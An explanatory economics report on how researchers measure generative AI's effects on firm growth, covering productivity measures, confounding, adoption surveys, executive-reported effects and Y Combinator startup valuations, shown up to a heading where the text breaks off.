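# Measuring the economic effects of generative AI on firm growth: methods, confounds and early evidence

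## What is being measured when people ask whether AI makes firms grow?

Generative AI systems produce text, code or images on request. They include ChatGPT, Claude and coding agents (programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision). Companies began adopting them in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have since tried to find out whether the companies that use them grow faster, produce more per worker, or change how many people they employ.

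Whether AI makes a firm grow depends heavily on what "grow" means, since a firm can sell more while employing fewer people. It also depends on how much the firm would have grown without AI. Much of the research counts AI of every kind, including older machine learning and robots, so a finding about "AI" is often not about generative tools such as ChatGPT.

### The outcomes

Revenue is what a firm takes in from sales, and headcount is the number of people it employs. Researchers often use both, partly because the records exist. For example, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links 21,559 American firms' payments for generative AI to workforce records and tracks headcount.

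Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. The official American measure, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook, is real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. Studies of individual firms seldom have data on hours or prices, so they use revenue per employee instead, as *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) does for large listed American companies.

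Revenue per employee can mislead when it is used in place of value added per employee. Take Larch, an invented software company with 100 employees and $20 million in revenue. It buys $8 million of goods and services a year, so its value added (revenue minus what it buys from others) is $12 million. Suppose Larch lets ten people go and spends $1 million on AI subscriptions and contractors that do the same work. Revenue per employee rises by 11 percent, from $200,000 to about $222,000, but value added per employee rises by less than 2 percent, from $120,000 to about $122,000. Most of the apparent gain comes from replacing payroll costs with purchases from other firms. This problem is relevant to AI because firms mostly rent it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 734 American finance executives about AI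 in general, which found that subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of AI spending at small firms and 54 percent at large ones.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to do better. It is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the growth of all the measured inputs, each weighted by its share of costs. When the inputs are labour and capital, the link to labour productivity is:

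Δ ln(Y/L) = α Δ ln(K/L) + Δ ln A

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, A is TFP, and α is the weight on capital, for which Baslandze and colleagues use 0.30 in most service industries. The first term on the right is capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. If Larch's output per worker rises by 5 percent while its capital per worker rises by 10 percent, the extra capital accounts for 3 percentage points and TFP for the other 2.

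The executives in that survey expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 1.8 percent in 2026, with capital deepening accounting for only about 15 percent of the gain. Because the calculation starts from revenue, the rest includes higher prices and any change in what firms buy from suppliers, as well as efficiency. The capital contribution is also uncertain because company accounts capture spending on training and reorganised work only imperfectly, as the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) notes.

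Valuation, the price investors put on a firm, differs from other outcomes because it depends on expected future profits. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI gained about 5 percent in value relative to other firms in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, as reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). AI exposure is the share of a firm's tasks that AI could perform, whether or not anyone there uses it. Two weeks is far too short for the tool to have changed what those firms produced, so investors were pricing future profits. They may have expected some of those profits to come from a smaller wage bill.

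Yotzov and colleagues asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI of all kinds would affect their firms over the next three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. The figures are consistent because productivity growth is roughly output growth minus employment growth. Whether they amount to growth depends on whether a firm's size is measured by its sales or its jobs. These are forecasts, however, and more than 90 percent of the same executives said AI had not changed their firms' employment over the previous three years.

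### Why employment could go either way

Suppose AI lets each person at Larch produce 10 percent more. The company could then make the same output with 91 people instead of 100, or it could cut its prices, win more business and hire. We can't tell from economic theory alone which will happen.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works through the logic for a whole industry. Output is A × L, where L is labour and A is output per worker. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a unit, p = w/A, where w is the wage. If customers buy the quantity D(p) at that price, the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. A rise in A therefore pulls in two directions: each unit takes less labour, but the lower price sells more units. For small changes the net result is

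percentage change in L = (ε − 1) × percentage change in A

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Above 1, higher productivity creates jobs in the industry. Below 1 it destroys them.

If Larch were the whole industry, a 10 percent productivity gain would cut the price by about 9 percent. With an elasticity of 2, unit sales would rise by 21 percent and the staff would grow from 100 to 110. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain would raise unit sales by only 5 percent, and the staff would fall to about 95.

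Both outcomes have occurred, sometimes in the same industry. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. The broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s. Bessen argues that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, most people have less of it than they would like, so they buy much more when the price falls. Once they own enough shirts and curtains, further price cuts increase sales very little.

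Fortune (2026) raises a question about office work that is still open: whether making legal memos, financial models and consulting decks cheaper to produce would bring out unmet demand, as with cloth in 1820, or whether clients were already buying about as many as they wanted, as with cloth in 1990.

Bessen's result may not apply to a single firm, which can take customers from its rivals, so its sales usually respond more to its price than the industry's sales do. Firms that adopt AI could therefore hire while their industry loses jobs. Prices also affect productivity figures. If Larch keeps its old prices and makes the same output with 91 people, its revenue per employee rises by 10 percent. In Bessen's competitive case, revenue per employee stays the same because the price falls as fast as output per worker rises. A researcher with only revenue and headcount data would wrongly conclude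 that AI had no effect, because the whole gain went to customers through lower prices.

AI can also benefit firms without lowering their costs. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, productivity gains were associated with using AI to improve products and reach customers, but had no robust link to cutting labour costs. Large firms still expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 percent in 2026, while small firms expected a slight increase.

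### What would have happened anyway

Suppose now that Larch starts paying for generative AI in January, with 100 employees, and has 118 a year later. Some or all of that growth may have causes other than the AI. Larch may have raised money from investors the previous autumn, or its whole industry may have been hiring. It may have been growing at 12 percent a year since long before its staff first used generative AI, or a new chief executive may have decided both to buy the software and to hire more people.

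The treatment effect of AI on a firm is the difference between the firm's actual outcome and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same firm had it not adopted AI. If Larch would have reached 112 people without AI, the effect is 6 more jobs. If it would have reached 121, the effect is 3 fewer jobs, even though the company grew. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every study has to estimate it, usually from firms that did not adopt.

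Those firms may be a poor guide. Say that adopters like Larch go from 100 to 118 on average, that they would have reached 112 without AI, and that non-adopters go from 100 to 105. The simple comparison gives 13 jobs:

118 − 105 = (118 − 112) + (112 − 105) = 6 + 7

Only the 6 is the effect of AI. The 7 comes from selection, because firms that adopt AI already differ from firms that do not. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that selection can be arbitrarily large without random assignment. Assigning AI to firms by lottery would make it zero on average, but firms decide for themselves whether to adopt AI.

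There is good evidence of substantial selection. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used managers' statements on earnings calls to identify which of 13,331 listed firms used AI (again in the broad sense). Before adopting AI, these firms were already larger and growing faster than the others. Yotzov and colleagues likewise found AI use more common at larger, more productive and better-paying firms. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that heavy adopters did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. One explanation it offers is that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

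A confounder is a third factor that affects both adoption and growth. Larch's funding round is one, since the same money pays for the subscriptions and the salaries. Confounders can produce declines too. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, observes that some of the layoffs companies attribute to AI appear to be meant to free up cash for AI investment or to reverse pandemic over-hiring.

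Fixed effects, the standard first defence, are controls that remove everything shared within a group, such as all the observations from one firm or all the firms in one quarter. Rice and Guerrini use both kinds. A firm fixed effect removes Larch's permanent traits, such as a good location, and a quarter fixed effect removes a hiring boom that lifts every company equally. Neither removes the effect of a funding round that Larch, but not its competitors, received in the quarter it adopted AI. To account for that, a study needs comparison firms that show how the adopters would have changed without AI, and the assumption that it has them is usually the weakest point in its argument.

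Studies often report results in log points, a unit of proportional change equal to 100 times the change in the natural logarithm. Larch's growth from 100 to 118 people is 18 percent, or 16.6 log points. Economists like the unit because a rise and the fall that reverses it are the same size. If Larch drops back to 100 people, it loses the same 16.6 log points, whereas in percentages it gained 18 and lost about 15. For changes of 1 or 2 percent, the two units are practically the same.

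Estimates also come with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the result could vary by chance depending on which firms were sampled. A method that produces 95 percent intervals will capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to remove about 502,000 American jobs in 2026, with an interval from 262,000 to 741,000. For manufacturing and construction, the estimate was 58,000 jobs lost, but the interval ran from 124,000 lost to 9,000 gained, so the result is consistent with no effect there. These intervals account only for sampling error. An estimate with a narrow interval can still be wrong if the executives are bad forecasters or, in other studies, if the firms that adopted AI would have grown faster anyway.

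### When the data were collected

Three dates come up again and again in this research.

- **March 2022:** the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates from near zero. They passed 5 percent in 2023.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **2025:** coding agents such as Claude Code came into wide use.

The first two are only eight months apart, which complicates comparisons of firms "before and after ChatGPT". Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to work by Iscenko and Millet described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*.

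The third date limits what older data can show. A study whose data end in 2024 tests the tools of 2024, which for most workers meant a chatbot in a browser window. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) summarises one of the most careful of these studies, by Humlum and Vestergaard, who followed 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations up to December 2024. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 2 percent. This is strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years but provides very little about agents, which Imas, writing in early 2026, thought were still too new to show up in the data.

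More recent data do not entirely solve the problem. Rice and Guerrini's figures go up to the end of 2025, but their adopters include firms that took up machine learning years before ChatGPT and have been counted as adopters ever since. Their estimates for the period after ChatGPT therefore mix firms new to generative AI with firms that had been using older kinds of AI since the 2010s.

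## How do we know which firms use generative AI, and what do they say it has done?

No register lists the firms that use generative AI, so economists infer adoption from what firms tell surveyors, what they buy, whom they hire and what their managers tell investors. The resulting estimates differ widely. At the end of 2025, the Census Bureau put the share of American firms using any kind of AI at about 18 percent, while a survey of executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put it at 78 percent.

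### Asking firms

The main official source on firms' AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and divides them into six panels. Each panel gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks on a staggered schedule, so the Bureau has new results every two weeks. About 10 percent of the businesses, or 117,000 firms, responded between November 2025 and February 2026. This low response rate could bias the results if firms that use AI are more or less willing to fill in government forms than similar firms that don't.

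Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". If the marketing team at Larch, the invented software company, wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT and nobody else there used AI, Larch would answer no under a strict reading. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent almost at once. The rate rose because firms were now reporting uses that the old question left out, not because they had rushed to adopt AI that month.

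Even the new wording may miss many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the American survey with the European Union's, which lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. Across Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms used AI in production, so at the European ratio about 34 percent would have used it for some purpose. The reworded American question produced half that figure. The wording may explain the gap, since a manager who doesn't think of automatic transcription as AI may still tick a box marked "speech recognition". Two longer Census Bureau questionnaires with more detailed lists also produced higher rates than its standard question. Another possible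 explanation is that American firms differ from European ones.

The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new question, which mentions the old name and gives new examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding. After the change, 13.9 percent of businesses answered that they did not know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The share had been 10 to 11 percent at the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. Because the name and the examples changed together, it will be hard to tell whether later changes in the adoption rate are real.

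The last figures from before the renaming show AI use growing fast. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6 percent of businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025. Willison calculated from the same survey that the rate was about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent among those with fewer than 50.

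Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior managers through four standing panels run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The American and British panels recruit by telephone, confirm each person's position and are unpaid, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the managers chose from a list of technologies their firm might use: text generation with large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT), visual content creation, machine learning for data or for images, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or something else. A firm counted as an AI user if its manager ticked any of them. By that definition, 69 percent of firms used AI, but only 41 percent used language models to generate text. The share using any AI was 59 percent in Australia, 65 percent in Germany, 71 percent in Britain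 and 78 percent in the United States.

### Why the rates run from 18 to 78 percent

Adoption rates differ partly because surveys weight firms differently. A firm-weighted rate counts every business equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each in proportion to its staff and so measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56 percent of the jobs. If those firms all used AI and no others did, the firm-weighted rate would be 0.9 percent and the employment-weighted rate 56 percent. The Census headline rate is firm-weighted. The American, British and German executive surveys are employment-weighted, so the figure of "69 percent of firms" mostly reflects the share of workers at firms that use AI.

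Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit counted are probably the biggest reason for the gap. Census Bureau data suggest that weighting alone can't be the main reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting by employment raises the 18 percent figure to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points.

Differences in what counts as use explain more of the gap between the surveys. The Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and they did at 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent weighted by employment. Some of those firms had not adopted AI in any business function, so their staff were using it without a company decision to adopt it. The figure for American executives falls from 78 to 54 percent if only language models count. Comparing 41 with 54 percent is about the closest match these surveys allow, and it leaves a gap of roughly 13 points,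 though the questions still differ.

| Who was asked, late 2025 to early 2026 | What counted as use | Weighting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, Census | AI in any business function | firms | 18% |
| US firms, Census | AI in any business function | employment | 32% |
| US firms, Census | workers using AI in tasks | firms | 23% |
| US firms, Census | workers using AI in tasks | employment | 41% |
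| US workers, Real-Time Population Survey | own use of generative AI at work | workers | 41% |
| US executives, Atlanta Fed | large language models | employment | 54% |
| US executives, Atlanta Fed | any listed AI technology | employment | 78% |
| Executives in four countries | any listed AI technology | mostly employment | 69% |

The two 41 percent figures for American workers match by coincidence. One is the share who work at a firm where some workers use AI, and the other is the share who use generative AI themselves. Only 12 percent of workers had used generative AI daily in the week before they answered.

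Survey results also depend on who answers. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas in ChatGPT's early days firms worried about security had a reason to play it down. The person who fills in the Census form may not know whether colleagues use AI. The survey date matters as well, since the British rate rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year.

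Some published rates are higher still because of who is in the sample. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Allen recommends using the Census for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of people who use it, and the executive survey for an upper bound on how many people have access to it at work. But to study firm growth, researchers need to know whether a particular firm, such as Larch, uses generative AI and when it started. A survey can be wrong about many individual firms even when its national rate is right.

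### Payments, hiring and other traces

Payment records show which firms buy AI products and when. Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and expense software, counts a customer as an adopter in any month when that customer pays for an AI product. By September 2026, 55.9 percent of the businesses in its index were adopters. Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or idea of what "AI" means. They also track generative AI more closely than most measures do, because the AI vendors firms pay most often are OpenAI and Anthropic.

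Spending records don't capture free tools, AI features built into other software, or how intensively a firm uses what it buys, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A firm whose staff all use free accounts is therefore counted as a non-adopter, while a firm where one manager has a forgotten $20 subscription is counted as an adopter unless the researcher sets a minimum level of spending. Ramp's sample is also limited to companies that chose to buy its software, so it is not a random sample of American businesses.

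Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses these records to criticise the official statistics. It blames the undercount on the old question, which asked about producing goods and services, and the jump after the rewording shows that this complaint was right. But Ramp compared the Census figure with its own payment rate of 46.6 percent, which is far above what even the new question found. Much of that difference probably comes from Ramp's mix of customers.

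Usage logs kept by AI providers and software platforms are the best record of how intensively a firm uses AI, because they show how often its staff use a tool and sometimes what they use it for. But each provider's logs cover only its own tools, so a firm whose staff switched to another provider's chatbot would look as if it had stopped using AI.

An older method identifies firms that use AI by checking whether they advertise jobs requiring AI skills or have employees who list such skills on their résumés. It fits generative AI badly because firms no longer need to hire people to build AI in order to use it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports from the Census survey that just over 1 percent of adopters had hired anyone with AI skills in order to use AI, and that 64 percent had changed nothing about the business. A measure based on hiring would therefore miss nearly all of today's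 adopters. The firms it does find build AI systems, and they may grow for different reasons than firms that buy subscriptions.

Rice and Guerrini based their measure on earnings calls, which go back many years. But only listed companies hold them, and managers choose what to mention. A chief executive may describe a pilot project in one department as a transformation, or may not mention AI until the firm has used it for a year, so that the study dates the adoption a year late.

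Researchers can calculate a firm's occupational exposure score without asking whether it uses AI. They estimate what share of each occupation's tasks AI could perform, then average over the firm's employees. Any firm with staffing records can have a score, and if the records predate ChatGPT, the firm's later growth can't have influenced the score. However, two law firms with identical staff get the same score even if one bans ChatGPT. Studies that use these scores compare firms with different mixes of occupations, so anything else that affected more exposed firms differently, such as higher interest rates, can look like an effect of AI.

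### What a wrong label does to an estimate

Suppose that firms using AI grow by 15 percent a year and firms not using it grow by 5 percent, a true gap of 10 points. Now suppose that 20 percent of recorded adopters are really non-users, and 20 percent of recorded non-adopters are really users. Average growth in the two recorded groups is

recorded adopters: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13

recorded non-adopters: 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

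and the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10. Writing *a* for the share of recorded adopters who are non-users and *b* for the share of recorded non-adopters who are users, the general rule is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

When *a* and *b* are both one half, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the measured gap disappears. Adding more firms makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias. A researcher who knew *a* and *b* could divide the 6 by 0.6 to get back to 10. But finding *a* and *b* requires a correct list of users to check the labels against, and a researcher who had that list would use it instead of the labels.

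A strict measure of AI use can distort the estimated gap between users and non-users as much as a careless one. If all of the 18 percent of firms that the Census records as users do use AI, but the true share is 50 percent, then 32 of the other 82 percent are users too, and *b* is 39 percent. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.1 because the comparison group includes users. This error grows as AI spreads if the measure fails to keep up.

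The rule also assumes that mislabelled firms grow like the group they actually belong to. When they don't, labelling errors can create a false effect. Suppose AI has no effect on growth and firms generally grow by 5 percent, but a few firms that don't use AI grow by 15 percent and boast about AI on their earnings calls. If those firms make up a fifth of recorded adopters, adopters appear to grow by 7 percent, and AI appears to add 2 points to growth.

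Firms correctly labelled as adopters still differ in how much they use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. An estimated "effect of adoption" in these years is therefore mostly the effect of light use, and might be a poor guide to the effect on a firm that has reorganised its work around coding agents.

### What firms say AI has done

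Another approach is to ask firms directly how AI has affected them instead of making the comparison. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firm's number of employees and volume of sales per employee over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. Executives chose from five answers: a large increase (more than 5 percent), a small increase, no effect, a small decrease or a large decrease. To calculate averages, the researchers counted a large change as 7.5 percent and a small one as 2.5 percent.

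Most executives had seen no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89 percent had seen none on productivity. On average, executives reported a 0.29 percent gain in productivity and no change in employment. But many of those who saw no effect work at firms that don't use AI. If all the firms reporting a productivity effect were among the 69 percent that use AI, about one in six firms using AI had noticed one.

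Expectations were several times larger:

| AI's effect according to | Productivity, past 3 years | Employment, past 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years | Employment, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executives | +0.24% | −0.09% | +2.25% | −1.19% |
| UK executives | +0.29% | −0.14% | +1.86% | −1.36% |
| German executives | +0.24% | +0.07% | +0.87% | −0.06% |
| Australian executives | +0.49% | +0.32% | +0.92% | +0.05% |
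| US employees | +0.49% | +0.33% | +0.92% | +0.45% |

Almost all the expected job losses are at American and British firms. In Britain, the expected loss rose from 0.8 percent when the Bank of England's panel first answered the question in early 2025 to 1.4 percent about nine months later. British firms that expected to shrink thought hiring fewer people would account for about two-thirds of the reduction, and existing staff leaving would account for the rest. Still, 63 percent of executives across the four countries expected AI to have no effect on employment at their firms over the next three years.

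The averages depend on the 7.5 percent convention, which counts a firm that expects to replace a third of its staff the same as one that expects to replace 6 percent. If a few firms are planning drastic cuts, the survey will understate the total.

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, Tabarrok reports, 2.8 percent of firms answered that AI had increased it and 2.6 percent that AI had decreased it. Two years later the shares were 2.3 and 2.0 percent, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The shares changed little even though generative AI had improved enormously and far more firms were using it. Weighting by employment made little difference. The bureau did not ask how many jobs were involved, so subtracting one share from the other doesn't give the net effect on employment.

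Tasks changed more than jobs did. About a tenth of adopters reported that AI now did something an employee used to do. Among these firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent.

Bonney and colleagues also found that, among firms using AI, those that had put it into more business functions or had invested more in making it work were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After accounting for this, they found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and job losses. The firms that used AI most broadly were also performing better commercially. These are correlations, and a firm that is doing well can more easily afford to experiment, but they fit the idea that headcount rarely changes when individual employees use a chatbot and sometimes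 does when management reorganises a process around AI.

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of the firms had invested in AI. Among those that had not, 42 percent thought the technology was too immature. The median firm had 118 employees, and the median planned investment for 2026 was $35,000, although a few very large firms raised the mean to $8.3 million.

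These researchers measured AI's effect on labour productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly, and the average answer was a gain of 1.8 percent for 2025 and 3.0 percent for 2026. They also asked separately about AI's effects on revenue and employment, and calculated productivity gains from those answers. The calculated gains for 2025 were smaller, at about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The calculated gains for 2026 are roughly twice as large, and exceed 2 percent in finance and other high-skill services.

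Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reason is delay. A team may work faster or better some time before customers pay more for the result. Or executives may overestimate the gain when they think about AI in general and become more cautious when they have to give a figure for revenue. We can't tell from this survey which explanation is right, but later surveys could help, since delayed revenue should eventually arrive.

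### Can executives know?

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of their own firms, and they have some evidence. For years, executives on their American and British panels have forecast their firms' sales and employment, and the researchers can check those forecasts a year later. Firms that expected to grow faster generally did, but in the larger comparisons an extra percentage point of expected growth in sales or employment went with only about half a point of extra actual growth.

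Firms are also good at predicting whether they will use AI. EIG, an American economic policy organisation, found that the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months closely matched the share using it six months later. Firms' answers to the Census survey in April 2026 implied that about 22 percent would be using AI by the autumn, and the actual share was slightly higher.

A good record on these questions doesn't mean that executives can accurately estimate the effects of AI. Larch's finance chief can look up how many people the company employs, and next year can see whether a forecast came true. But AI's share of any growth depends on how much the company would have grown without it, which no accounting system records. Executives who report AI's effect in a survey have to separate it by intuition from everything else affecting the firm. Baslandze and colleagues see this direct reporting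 as an advantage of their survey, because researchers don't have to separate the effects themselves.

Survey answers about AI's effect on productivity vary accordingly. Both research teams surveyed American executives in the last weeks of 2025. Executives in one survey reported that AI had raised productivity by 0.24 percent over three years, while those in the other reported 1.8 percent in a single year. The samples and weights differ, and the larger figure may cover only firms that had invested in AI. But even if it does, and the other firms gained nothing, the average across all firms would still be about 1 percent, four times the three-year figure. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked the question.

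Executives may also answer "no effect" when the effect is too small to notice. Hardly any would notice a 0.5 percent rise in sales per employee amid the normal ups and downs of a business. If every firm that reported no productivity effect to Yotzov and colleagues had gained 0.5 percent, the true average would be about 0.7 percent instead of 0.29 percent. Nine in ten executives saw no effect, which is good evidence against large, widespread effects up to the end of 2025 but much weaker evidence against small ones. Small effects could still matter if they accumulated across the economy.

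Surveying employees doesn't settle the question, because the American employees in the last row of the table expected AI to add jobs at their firms, while American executives expected it to remove them. Executives know the hiring plans and employees know more about the tools' daily use, but both groups also have motives for believing what they do.

Executives' answers are most credible when they describe a decision, such as closing a data-entry department because software now does the work. Effects that come from other people's use of AI are the ones they report least credibly. If a competitor uses AI to undercut a firm's prices and the firm stops hiring, its finance chief may well blame weak demand and truthfully answer that the firm's own use of AI had no effect on jobs.

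## Are companies founded since ChatGPT growing faster than earlier ones?

Researchers can compare startups by founding date without finding out which firms use AI, because they need only the founding dates and some measure of size. A software company founded in 2019 spent its first three years without ChatGPT, while one founded in 2024 could use generative AI from its first day. If the tools help firms grow, the newer companies should be larger at a given age than the older ones were.

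The evidence from startup cohorts (groups of firms founded or funded in the same period) is mixed. Companies that went through the accelerator Y Combinator after ChatGPT's release had lower valuations than their predecessors had at the same age, but payment records show recent startups earning revenue much faster than earlier ones. All of this evidence classifies companies by date or by whether they sell an AI product, not by whether they use generative AI.

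### Age, calendar year and founding date

A startup's revenue depends on its age, because companies take time to find customers. It also depends on the calendar year, since a boom helps firms of every age. And it may depend on the founding date, if companies that start out with AI work differently from ones that add it later. One equation links the three:

calendar year = founding year + age

Suppose startups founded in 2021 earned an average of $1 million at age one, and startups founded in 2024 earned an average of $1.5 million at the same age. The newer companies may have earned more because they had better tools, or because customers were spending more in 2025, when they turned one, than in 2022, when the older companies did. Comparing both groups in 2025 would remove the difference in year, but one group would be four years old and the other one year old.

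Adding more cohorts doesn't fix this. Say an economist fits the equation

ln(revenue) = a × age + p × calendar year + c × founding year

to thousands of startups. Raising *a* and *c* by any number *k*, and lowering *p* by the same *k*, changes the prediction by k × (age + founding year − calendar year), which is always zero. The equation therefore fits equally well whether each year's founders are better than the last or the market is improving. To choose between the two, the economist has to assume something or bring in other information.

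A sudden break is easier to interpret than a steady trend. If a boom began in 2025, older companies should have sped up that year too, so comparing them with new companies in the same year can help separate a boom from other causes. But this check is less useful for AI, because a company founded in 2019 can also start using a coding agent in 2025. If the agent helps old and new companies equally, the comparison would show no effect of AI, even though both had gained.

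### Y Combinator companies by valuation

Y Combinator invests small sums in very young startups and gives them about three months of advice and training. It admits startups in batches and publishes a list of them. *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly* (Xodarap, 2025) used that list to test whether the batches since ChatGPT had grown faster than earlier ones. A language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, searched the web for each company's valuation at yearly intervals after the programme. Xodarap adjusted the results for inflation, checked a random sample, and went through the 20 most valuable companies at each age by hand.

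The analysis treats every company in a batch from 2023 onwards as a user of generative AI and every earlier company as a non-user. It ranks companies by valuation rather than growth rate, but the two rankings should be similar because all the companies are worth very little when they join.

| | One year after the programme | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation, batches before 2023 | $13.3M | $46.1M |
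| Average valuation, batches from 2023 | $7.9M | $13.3M |
| Recent batches' share of companies with data | 34% | 16% |
| Places expected in the top 20 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Places held in the top 20 | 1 (Legora) | 1 (Tennr) |
| Chance of holding one place or none | 0.3% | 15% |

The poor averages for recent batches are the weaker half of the evidence because startup outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Airbnb was worth $1.9 billion two years after its batch of 16 companies, so it alone added about $119 million to that batch's average. In the summer 2025 batch of 159 companies, the same success would have added $12 million. If Y Combinator admits more companies without finding more successes like Airbnb, the average falls even though no company is growing more slowly. Xodarap therefore puts more trust in the top-20 lists.

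The last row of the table tests those lists. Let *s* be the recent batches' share of the companies. If every company has the same chance of a place, and one company's success has no bearing on another's, the probability that recent batches hold one place or none is

(1 − s)²⁰ + 20 × s × (1 − s)¹⁹

With a share of 16 percent, the probability of getting this result by luck is about 15 percent, so it is weak evidence. With a share of 34 percent, the probability is about 0.3 percent, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the one-year list. Because 12 companies appear on both lists, the lists don't count as separate confirmations.

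Neither assumption is quite true. Startups that raise money in the same boom all get high prices, so their successes are not independent, and lopsided lists are more common than the formula implies. The boom batches of 2019 to 2021 hold 11 of the 20 one-year places, and the recent batches hold one of the other nine. With the boom batches excluded, the recent batches must make up more than 34 percent of the remaining companies, so the probability that they would get one or none of the nine places by chance is at most about 13 percent. It would be about 2 percent if the boom batches were a third of the data. The boom probably explains some of the shortage but perhaps not all of it.

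The odds of appearing in the data were also unequal. A company from 2009 whose early valuation is still easy to find is likely to be one that became famous, which makes the older batches look better than they were. Xodarap expects a bias in the other direction, because the language model may have credited new startups with the valuations of older companies of the same name. (At least three Y Combinator companies are called Apollo.)

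Private valuations are also slow to change, because a company usually gets a new one only when it raises money. AtoB, Cruise, Newfront, Postscript and Observe.AI have the same valuation on both lists. They may have raised nothing in the second year, or the model may have found one figure and used it twice. Either way, these valuations don't measure how much those companies grew between their first and second years.

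Timing also limits the result. By September 2025, the only post-ChatGPT batches that had been out of the programme for two years were those of 2023, so the two-year comparison covers companies that started with the earliest versions of ChatGPT. Xodarap acknowledges that tools good enough to affect valuations may have existed for only about six months. Another caveat is that Y Combinator may no longer attract the best founders, since the most prominent AI startups, such as the coding company Cursor, didn't go through it. Legora and Tennr, the two recent companies that did make the lists, both sell generative AI products.

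Xodarap concludes that any boost from AI was smaller than the harm from higher interest rates and similar causes, and must therefore have been relatively small. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because if those causes were enough to cut valuations by more than half, even a large boost from AI might not have made up for them.

### Ten percent a week

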